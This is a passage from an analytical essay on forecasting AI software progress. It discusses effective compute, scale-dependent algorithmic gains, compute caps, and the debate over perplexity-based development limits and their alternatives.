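A forecaster who puts the historical trend into a model with fixed hardware is using the top row. The third row fits the question better, but it assumes that researchers will make another discovery as big as the Transformer about every eight years. The bottom row assumes no such discovery and is probably too pessimistic, because the GPT-2 figure suggests progress at small scale that the decomposition leaves out. The five-year forecasts range from 2-fold to 500-fold, which is too wide a spread to treat as ordinary statistical error around one rate.

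Forethought is unsure whether this makes an explosion more or less likely. The simple reading is that software improves more slowly when compute is fixed, which makes an explosion less likely. But that assumes the future will resemble the past, and larger budgets may bring new methods within reach. Forethought thinks there may be more room for progress at larger scales, and compares this to brains. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can.

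The timing of a discovery also matters if its value grows with scale. A method that would multiply compute by 3 today might multiply it by 100 by the time somebody finds it, whereas one that multiplies compute by 3 at every scale has about the same value if it is found two years late. An AI system that started improving its own software after a long build-up of hardware might therefore make very large gains quickly, even though the hardware was no longer growing. Forethought concludes that scale dependence can be part of a plausible argument for or against an explosion.

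On policy, it concludes more firmly that if much of the yearly fall in compute requirements came from growing budgets, a cap on compute would last longer by itself and restricting research would be less necessary. The proposed agreement to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP would also prohibit research on better algorithms, though its drafters admit that this may be "controversial and normally a bad idea". They worry that compute requirements fall threefold each year, which would undo a hundredfold restriction in a little over four years. The table shows how much longer the cap would last if budgets explain part of the fall, although gains measured at 10^18 FLOP may be a poor guide to runs a million times larger.

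### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different number for policy. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Eight days later *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

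Perplexity avoids some of the trouble with effective compute. It measures a result, so nobody has to choose a baseline method or decide how much of an improvement came from chips and how much from ideas. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to compute alone, because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. A cap on FLOP would not restrict those gains.

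In a reply on 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but saw drawbacks in using it to set a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two problems that Anthropic raised. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

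Measuring software progress by pretraining loss can leave out much of the improvement. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how large this gap is in general. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. If it carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, stopping developers from lowering perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow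 progress by less than that, since developers would put more effort into other improvements.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki had already acknowledged. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it isn't tied to tests that call for any particular action, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The unknown floor makes it hard to say how big a step each new limit would allow. Suppose the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−0.1), where *C* is effective compute, and the next limit is 0.1 lower than the last. Reaching the new limit takes about 9 times as much effective compute if the reducible loss is now 0.5, but about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.2.

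They also explain how a developer might game the limit. They say it is surely possible to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text wherever a Z appeared. If one word-fragment in 500 contained a Z and the model gave each of these a probability of *e*^(−20), its loss would rise by 0.04. That would hide about three months of progress at the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's record, a fall of 0.156 a year. An auditor would probably spot something so crude, but there may be subtler ways to do it.

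Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and could be part of a larger set of rules. That seems about right. Kaplan's distinction between a research tool and a limit also applies to effective compute, because a number that predicts well when nobody is trying to influence it can stop predicting well once companies have a reason to change it.

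### Other ways to report software progress

Solow said he would give up the production function when something better came along. There are a few possible replacements for effective compute, but each has drawbacks.

The easiest alternative to a single number is a range across baselines, which needs no new experiments. The gain from replacing the LSTM would be reported as 365 to 3,600, depending on which model's budget is fixed. People may mistake this range for a margin of error, but its two ends are answers to different questions, and each could be exactly right. A takeoff model that drew its inputs at random from such a range would treat a choice of question as uncertainty about one fact, so every number in the range needs a label giving its baseline and budget.

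Forecasters could also report physical compute, pretraining loss, performance after reinforcement learning and the cost of running the model as separate series. Nobody would then have to decide how many units of one are worth a unit of another. The separate series would show that GPT-4o and o3 had equal loss but very different abilities. Forecasting would be harder, because it would require an equation for how the components affect one another, and there is little data for estimating one. Baqaee and Farhi could tell economists to stop ignoring the detail because data and computing had become cheap, but training old architectures at the scale of today's largest models is still very expensive.

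Replacing effective compute with a capability index would mostly transfer the problem to the index. Lewis compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so a rise from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase as one from 85 to 100. Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a real meaning, but only as chances of beating an opponent. Price-based indexes take their weights from the market, but they also reflect changes in competition and profit margins.

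For takeoff models, the gain function looks like the best replacement. It keeps one level of software and adds one number for how the benefit changes with the size of the run:

$$\text{effective compute} = S \times \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma} \times C$$

*C*₀ is a stated reference budget, and *S* is the software factor at that budget. If γ is zero, this is the usual formula. The extra number γ can't describe gains that rise and then fall, like those from some data filters, and it doesn't turn loss into a measure of useful work. But it lets a modeller hold hardware fixed without also assuming that the historical trend in software would continue.

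Suppose measured software progress is threefold a year while compute grows 4.1-fold. If compute then stopped growing, software would still improve threefold a year with γ at zero, but only about 1.7-fold with γ at 0.39, the value for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Nobody knows the right value for all of today's methods together, least of all for reinforcement learning. Until somebody does the experiments to measure it, a modeller can at least run the simulation with both values and see whether the explosion still happens.
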